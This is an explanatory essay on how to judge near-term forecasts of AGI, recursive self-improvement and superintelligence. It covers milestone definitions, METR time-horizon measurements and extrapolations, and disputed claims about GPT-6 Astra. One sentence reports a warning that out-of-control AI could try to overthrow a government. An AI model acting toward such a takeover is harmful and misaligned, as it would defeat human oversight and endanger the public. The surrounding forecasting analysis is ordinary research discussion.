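# Timelines to AGI, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence: how to judge a confident near-term date

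## The dispute over dates, and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as matching human professionals at their work or taking over the research that produces better AI. As of December 2026, published forecasts differ by more than twenty years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Their group, the AI Futures Project, now expects roughly that. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert on a large panel surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence.

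These dates are for different events. A superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, exists roughly when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human researchers and have no AI. The panel's question was about a system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. A company could have the first and still lack the second, so in principle both dates could be right. But the dates conflict if the first event leads quickly to the second, and the AI Futures Project thinks it might. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

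Much of the recent movement in forecast dates goes back to one document. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Soon afterwards OpenAI published richer data on its own work and found only a small increase in the rate of progress. Forecasters therefore disagree about a few months of partly hidden evidence as well as about the distant future.

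From here on, the test case is the claim that *a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down*. The "will" here is importantly firmer than the AI Futures Project's "will likely".

### AGI, RSI and ASI

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. People disagree about how capable it must be and how much of that work it must cover. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". Both were talking about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

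**Recursive self-improvement (RSI)** is AI helping to make better AI, which then helps more. It ranges from engineers writing code with an AI assistant to a loop with no humans in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that RSI has no single starting moment, though he finds it useful to talk about a point where it has clearly begun in earnest. A date for RSI therefore means little unless the forecaster says which point in that range it refers to.

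**Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it in almost the same words. In an essay summarised in the Russian-language article *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind instead defines ASI as AI that reliably outperforms large teams of specialists on tasks that take people years. Genewein also treats RSI as one of four routes from AGI to ASI, alongside further scaling, new technical paradigms, and very large numbers of AI agents working together.

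The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the term. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called the event a singularity because he thought the old ways of understanding human affairs would stop working there. He also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2005–2030 range is still open.

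Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on military technology. It spread in the 2000s, when Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and others wanted a name for the field's original aim of building broadly capable machines, rather than the narrow systems most researchers were then building. In the same decade, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote about Good's loop as "recursive self-improvement". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced its title term to general readers, with a definition close to the one above. With three terms for what Good had described as one machine and its consequences, forecasters could now give three different dates.

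### How the systems work and how people test them

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. In pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network and adjust those values so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, a procedure scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. It is harder where success is a matter of judgement or takes months to show, as in much of AI research.

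An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can search files, run programs, look at the results and continue, sometimes for hours. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, can greatly affect the agent's performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society.

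Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips carry out. Training compute goes into making a model, and inference compute goes into running it. A company can use more inference compute on a hard question by letting the model reason for longer, or it can use the same chips to run more copies of the model. Researchers use experimental compute to try out ideas before they commit to a large training run. AI that produces good research ideas still needs chips to test them on.

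*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers of recent progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation when a model answers, and agent scaffolding. Better algorithms and more chips contribute to all four, and forecasters often combine the two as "effective compute", meaning raw compute adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Genewein estimates that effective compute has grown at least tenfold a year over the past decade. Chips that deliver more compute for the money account for about 1.5-fold a year, and more efficient training algorithms for three- to sixfold. The rest came from rising investment, and that part of the growth will continue only if spending keeps increasing.

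Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated once the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Scores then flatten even if the systems are still improving. Scoring rules also limit which tasks a benchmark can include. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests which a machine can mark as success or failure favour clear-cut tasks over messier real work. He applies the point to METR's well-known chart of time horizons, which shows how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human would need.

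Outsiders also see only some of the models that exist, because AI companies use models internally before releasing them and never release others. A company could therefore reach a milestone such as SAR before anyone outside could confirm it. Unreleased models also make companies harder to compare. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, takes the strength of Google DeepMind's newest public models as evidence against a runaway lead for its rivals, but he grants that a gap in internal models probably remains.

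### What a forecast consists of

A usable forecast spreads probability over many dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An interval shows how widely the probability is spread. The middle half, for example, lies between the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 25% chance of having happened and the date by which that chance reaches 75%. Newspapers tend to print only the median, which doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is.

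Suppose that Anna and Ben are forecasting the same milestone and both have a median of 2032. The numbers are invented.

| Chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 25% |
| 2030 | 25% | 42% |
| 2032 | 50% | 50% |
| 2034 | 75% | 54% |
| 2050 | 99% | 75% |

Anna and Ben both say 2032, but that agreement is nearly useless because their forecasts are spread so differently. Anna's middle half runs from 2030 to 2034 and Ben's from 2027 to 2050. Ben gives 2027 more than twelve times the chance that Anna does, and he gives a one-in-four chance to a wait beyond 2050, which Anna all but rules out. A government that needs three years to prepare could take its time if it trusted Anna, but would have to start at once if it trusted Ben. It would then also need a plan in case nothing happened until the second half of the century.

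The mode, the single most likely year, is usually earlier than the median, because an event cannot arrive before today but can slip by decades, which gives most timelines a long tail on the late side. This difference matters for *AI 2027*, since many readers took the title for the forecast. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that announced it.

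Forecasts also have conditions. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, and gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The forecaster can consistently say that SAR is likely in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and that it probably won't arrive in 2027.

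The expert panel's median date of 2050 is conditional too, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the Forecasting Research Institute took the two medians from separate answers.

### "Could", "probably will" and "will"

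People who argue about 2027 are often defending claims of very different strength. Someone who says "It could happen by 2027" is committed to little more than a chance too large to ignore, which might be 5% or 30%. "It probably will" means more than 50%. "It will", if meant seriously, means 95% or more.

If 2027 ends with no SAR, the first claim is barely weakened and the third is wrong. A forecaster who said 60% loses some credibility but isn't refuted, since events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. The claim that SAR "could" arrive by then requires only that no known obstacle makes it very unlikely in the time left. To support "will", a forecaster needs evidence against every serious way it might fail or run late, including a slip from December 2027 to March 2028.

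The AI Futures Project's own post states its forecast with varying confidence. Its title says it "Looks Like" the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", while the text says SAR will "likely" arrive that year and attaches the condition about slowdowns. Others have made the forecast sound more certain. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) left out the condition. It also reported that the group had moved its timeline forward by five months, when the five months were how far the estimated speed-up ran ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Sceptics also overstate the group's confidence. Tadepalli correctly reports the 35–65% range for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, but then shortens it to "they predict superintelligence in 2027", which is too strong for a range centred on 50%.

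Sometimes one argument includes both claims about what is likely and claims about what is only possible. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) thinks much faster gains in AI capability are likely within a year or two. He also warns that out-of-control AI *could* try to overthrow a government as early as next year. This second claim describes a risk, and a reader who thinks he considers it likely has misread him. In Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate*, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner first raises the "possibility" of AGI as early as 2027–2028, and a few paragraphs later he "expects" it around then.

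Separating the claims shrinks some of the disagreement. Zvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", while the AI Futures Project considers it probable. Both firmly agree that it could happen. Zvi also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a possibility.

The possibility that something "could" happen by a given date is also enough reason to act. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the example of a plane that 30% of experts expect to explode. Nobody would board it just because the experts disagreed. But a reason for precaution is not evidence for the test claim, which is that it "will" happen by that date.

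A reader who meets a confident near-term date can first settle which event it refers to. The reader can then check the capability trends, how far test scores carry over to real work, how much AI is speeding up AI research, whether that speed-up would sustain itself, and what still separates automated research from superintelligence. After that, the reader can examine how the forecast itself works, the surveys and forecasting platforms, and the forecasters' records and interests, before turning the evidence into a probability.

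## Decide which event the date is for

"We will have AGI by 2028" is hard to prove wrong because it leaves AGI undefined. If the best AI at the end of 2028 is impressive but patchy, the forecaster can say that this is what they meant, and a critic can disagree. To make the claim checkable, the forecaster has to specify what the AI must be able to do, across how many kinds of work, how reliably, and at what cost. They also have to say who decides whether the AI qualifies, and whether people have to be using it or it only has to exist in a laboratory.

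A checkable version might read: "By 31 December 2028, at least one AI system, released or not, will complete week-long projects in 45 of these 50 office occupations. In nine cases out of ten, clients who don't know who did the work will rate it at least as highly as a median professional's. The work will cost no more than the professional's fee, and a panel that we name today will judge the result." The wording is clumsy, but changing any part of it can change the date. If the system must succeed in all 50 occupations, the date depends on whichever is hardest to automate. If it must match the professional in 999 cases out of 1,000, rare mistakes start to matter. If clients must be buying the work, the date also depends on contracts, regulation and habit.

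The choice of judge matters most when money depends on the verdict. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and that their agreement would restrict Microsoft's access to future technology if OpenAI's own nonprofit board declared AGI. By September 2026 the contract no longer depended on the term AGI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted by the technology writer Siegler).

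### What counts as AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), replaces the single threshold for AGI with a scale. It grades a general system by how well it does most non-physical tasks, compared with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
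| Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional AGI (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| ASI | Better than every human |

The level is the minimum that a system reaches on most tasks, so excelling only at chess doesn't raise it. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but they don't require a robot body. A system qualifies if it can do the work, even if the law or its owner stops it from doing so. Morris and colleagues placed the leading models of September 2023 at the Emerging level.

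According to "Levels of AGI", Competent AGI best fits many older definitions of the term, while the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is closer to Exceptional AGI. Two people who both say "AGI" can therefore mean systems two levels apart.

The scale is hard to apply because Morris and colleagues didn't list the tasks and declined to say what share of them a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, still reports a lack of empirical grounding and proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a basis for tests.

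Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, chose tests that are much easier to check. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question that now goes by the name "weakly general AI", is about a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person in conversation;
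- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its own answers, so four specialised programs under one name would not count. Either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

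Metaculus has a question with stricter criteria, about the first "general AI system". Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy with the same criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send images and audio as well as text. It must also assemble a model Ferrari with suitable robot hardware, average 90% on a broad exam with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

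The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is closer to the labour market. Its AGI must outperform a strong professional, meaning one at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation. "Every" makes this far stricter than the "most" in Google DeepMind's scale, because a single occupation where AI falls short is enough to delay the date.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as an AI that can learn every skill people can, just as efficiently as they do. An AI that already did every office job well would not meet this definition if it needed a million examples to learn a new job.

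The broader definitions are harder to check. An AI could pass all four tests for "weakly general AI" and still be unable to do anybody's job. Competent AGI is much closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet say with confidence whether a given system has reached it.

### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project forecasts four milestones of increasing capability. The first, an automated coder, exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), meets a similar test for all of AI research. The third is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The fourth is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025)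 defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The lower two milestones depend on what a company would prefer if it had to choose. A company could reach the automated-coder milestone while its engineers were still doing useful work, if losing the AI would hurt the company more than losing them. Reaching that milestone therefore doesn't mean that AI has replaced the engineers.

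No company actually faces this choice, so outsiders can't observe it. The claim that SAR will arrive in 2027 therefore specifies the capability and the scope fairly clearly, but not who would judge whether SAR had arrived. In practice, people would have to rely on the company's own account or on an outside evaluator with access to its staff and models.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

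A 2026 METR note by the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describes the confusion over the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). They write that everyone agrees RSI involves models' capabilities feeding back into how models improve. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, count any such feedback as RSI. Some reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore avoids "RSI" as a technical term and defines the separate ideas behind it.

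In its weakest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI assists researchers. Engineers use a model to write and debug code, and the next model arrives sooner. By this standard RSI began long ago, since AI has had feedback loops for many years. Most other technologies arguably have them too. In a recent case, OpenAI said that other models played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

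A stronger meaning is that AI does the research unaided. Cunningham and colleagues call research *automatable* when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ human researchers because of regulation or slowness to change, so research can be automatable for some time before companies automate it.

Acceleration means progress is getting faster. It can happen while humans make every decision, and it can come from a larger budget for chips rather than from AI. If help from AI doubles the pace once and the pace then stays there, progress is faster than before but no longer accelerating.

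In a *self-sustaining* acceleration, AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for a mathematical extreme in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. In their models, an explosion might not follow once a machine can design better machines, because new ideas can become harder to find or another input, such as computing power for experiments, can run short. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

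*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the start of self-amplifying RSI using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for outbreaks. When the number is above 1, the effects of improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they weaken. The number describes the whole research system, including its people and tools, so no particular level of intelligence triggers the change. A laboratory could cross the threshold before anyone noticed faster progress, or progress quickly for years without crossing it. If companies share their improvements, the industry could cross it even though no single company had.

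Another way to classify RSI is by what the AI improves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes improvements to code and designs, to data, and to the division of labour among many AI agents. It considers an explosive transition possible, particularly if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously across a wide range of abilities. People also use "self-improvement" for a model revising its own draft answer, which is much more limited.

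### Why one milestone doesn't guarantee the next

The higher milestones mostly imply the lower ones. An ASI would by definition be at least a TED-AI, and a TED-AI could presumably do AI research. But an AI can meet the definition of a lower milestone without meeting the definition of a higher one.

An automated coder may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. Zvi notes that much of the discussion in November 2026 treated this "research taste" as the main thing people still contribute.

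A SAR may be poor at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. A computer can often check whether a new training method works, so AI can practise on such problems repeatedly. It is much harder to check whether a legal strategy or a school curriculum was good, and there may be too little data to learn from. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while the AI's value to a law firm or a school rose slowly. Cunningham and colleagues admit that their clean division is a strong simplification, and that gains in narrow tasks could eventually spill over into broader ones.

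AGI could also arrive without speeding up AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows for a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation but costs five times as much. An AI company that spent its salary budget on this system would get a fifth of the working hours, so research would slow down unless the work was far better or faster. If a definition requires only most tasks, AI research could be one of the exceptions. Even cheap, excellent AI researchers would need chips to run their experiments.

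Zvi disagrees about how much these gaps matter, because he expects whoever has a SAR to use it to build better AI and quickly reach a TED-AI. He may be right, but that is a prediction about research and computing power, and it needs its own evidence. A forecaster who thinks TED-AI will come only by way of SAR can't give TED-AI a higher chance than SAR of arriving by the same date.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

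OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Greg Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, thought "it might be about this model", and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The headline of TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) left out these qualifications.

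Much of the excitement came from Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. Astra got that score in the provider's harness, and scored 62.7% in the standard one. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none".

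OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the 99.9% next to 7.8% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and mentions the harness in a footnote. But Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

OpenAI does have a case for using its own harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks earlier, showed that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's score. A human player doesn't lose their train of thought between moves, so it seems odd to discard the model's reasoning. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and Astra can't yet. The provider's score is also weaker evidence about Astra in particular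 than it seems. According to TNW, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which otherwise scores 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia, so if a perfect score made a system AGI, that combination would qualify too.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that they measure fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leave out many other aspects of AGI.

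For the definitions based on work, other results in OpenAI's launch post are more relevant. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data-science tasks and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. These scores are a weak basis for saying Astra is better than a professional. They don't prove it is worse either, because OpenAI published no human scores for comparison.

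| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Yes | Morris and colleagues already put the models of 2023 here |
| Competent AGI | Undecided | Nobody has compared Astra with median skilled adults across an agreed set of tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | OpenAI has published no comparison covering most economically valuable work |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Undecided | OpenAI's launch post has no Turing test and no run at *Montezuma's Revenge* |
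| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Not shown | The launch post has no robotic assembly either |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Very probably not | One occupation is enough to fail, and AI research is a likely one |
| ARC Prize | No | Astra scored 62.7% under the conditions that ARC Prize thinks an AGI should master |
| Automated coder | Undecided | Outsiders don't know what OpenAI would choose |
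| SAR, TED-AI and ASI | No | In November 2026 the AI Futures Project still expected SAR in the future |
| RSI as any feedback | Yes | Other models helped to supervise Astra's training |
| RSI as a self-sustaining loop | Probably not | A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues put the feedback in AI research below the threshold |

Two people may therefore agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Only the SAR row matters for the claim about 2027.

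### Changed definitions and swapped milestones

Some people change the definition after seeing the result. Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". Two years later, Brockman announced the AGI era without showing that Astra outperforms humans at most of that work.

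Critics do this too. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus fairly objected that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus had helped develop one definition of AGI and then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. To check either side, a reader can find the definition the speaker was using before the result came in and apply that one.

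A forecasting question's label can change while its tests stay the same. Metaculus once used the title "Artificial General Intelligence" for the four tests that now define "weakly general AI". The web address of a different Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (the one with the model Ferrari), still contains the words "artificial general intelligence". An old chart and a new one can therefore both be labelled "the Metaculus date for AGI" even though they track different questions.

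It's also easy to quote a date for one milestone as the date for another. In its forecast plots, the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, which has to match top experts. Competent AGI only has to match the median professional, so forecasts for the two can't be compared directly. Zvi writes of a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, but he explains in the same sentence that he means SAR or perhaps TED-AI, both of which are below ASI on the ladder. Restating the test claim as "AGI in 2027" would attach SAR's date to TED-AI, and the forecasters who call SAR likely in 2027 are less sure that TED-AI will arrive by then.

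## Read the capability trends and test an extrapolation

The best-known trend line in AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person, and the AI is usually several times faster. Extending the line far enough gives a date by which AI could complete a single task that would take a person a month or a year.

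### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks under the same conditions as the AI, and timed them. These professionals had about five years' experience on average. The tasks took them from one second to around 30 hours. One 3-second task was to recognise a type of file, and one 8-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one very slow person can't distort it much.

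AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR now runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%. With natural logarithms, it equals h × e^(−1.39/β).

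Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two points make β almost exactly 1, which simplifies the formula to p = h/(h + t). On a four-hour task, the model's predicted chance of success is 59/(59 + 240), or about 20%. The chance of success therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, and a model often has some chance of completing tasks much longer than its horizon.

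The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. If the line rises by b per day, the doubling time in days is log 2 divided by b. Kwa and colleagues got 212 days for 2019–2025, with a 95% interval of 171–249.

A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

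### The measurements from 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks them down into 157 tasks from a set called HCAST, five research-engineering problems and 66 actions that take under a minute.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
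| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The estimated doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR got 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (interval 107–161), and 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so later figures aren't perfectly comparable with these.

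Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, a number that *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls "likely noisy". In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the headline results that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work-week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is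 tenfold growth in a year. Both numbers are second-hand, but they are the most recent ones.

### Extending the line

To extend the trend, divide the target by the current horizon, count the doublings, and multiply by the doubling time:

days to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A work-month is 167 hours and a work-year is 2,000. A work-month is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and a work-year is 7.4. The table counts from early February 2026. Its longest doubling time, 207 days, lies between METR's two estimates for the whole period since 2019.

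| Doubling time | Work-month at 50% | Work-year at 50% | Work-month at 80% | Work-year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 | August 2028 | December 2029 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 | February 2030 | March 2032 |

The 80% columns start from an assumed 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. On that assumption, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays every date by between ten months and almost two years. Among the models in the 2025 paper, the gap was only about fivefold, which would make the 80% dates three to seven months earlier.

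The same sum run backwards is more useful for the claim about 2027. To reach each target by the end of that year, horizons would have to double at least this fast:

- every 183 days for a work-month at 50%;
- every 97 days for a work-month at 80%;
- every 94 days for a work-year at 50%;
- every 65 days for a work-year at 80%.

At the latest reported doubling time of 110 days, only the work-month target at 50% would be reached in time. The middle two targets would need slightly faster growth, and the last would need much faster growth than METR has measured over any long period. Nobody knows which of these targets, if any, a superhuman AI researcher has to reach. A forecaster who expects one in 2027 therefore has to argue that a modest horizon is enough, that growth will speed up, or that horizons are the wrong measure.

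Two rough checks on the extrapolation are possible. In March 2025, a naive extrapolation by Kwa and colleagues predicted that AI would reach 50% success on tasks that take a person a month of work between late 2028 and early 2031. The same method now gives a range about two to three years earlier, so the older trend line was too slow. The second check is Astra, released seven months after Opus 4.6. The three rates in the table imply horizons of about 62, 36 and 24 hours by then. Astra's horizon of a work-week, or 40 hours, is close to the 36 hours implied by the 131-day rate, though METR changed its tasks between the two releases.

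*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) runs a similar extrapolation and resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates. But it notes that the range reflects only which models are in the fit, not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. It also treats the dates as the continuation of a trend, not as forecasts of when AI will replace anything.

### Objections to the time horizon

**METR had few long tasks and estimated most of their lengths.** Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR acknowledges this. It had doubled the number of long tasks, which brought the top of Opus 4.5's interval down from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Kwa and colleagues argue that the slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's score.

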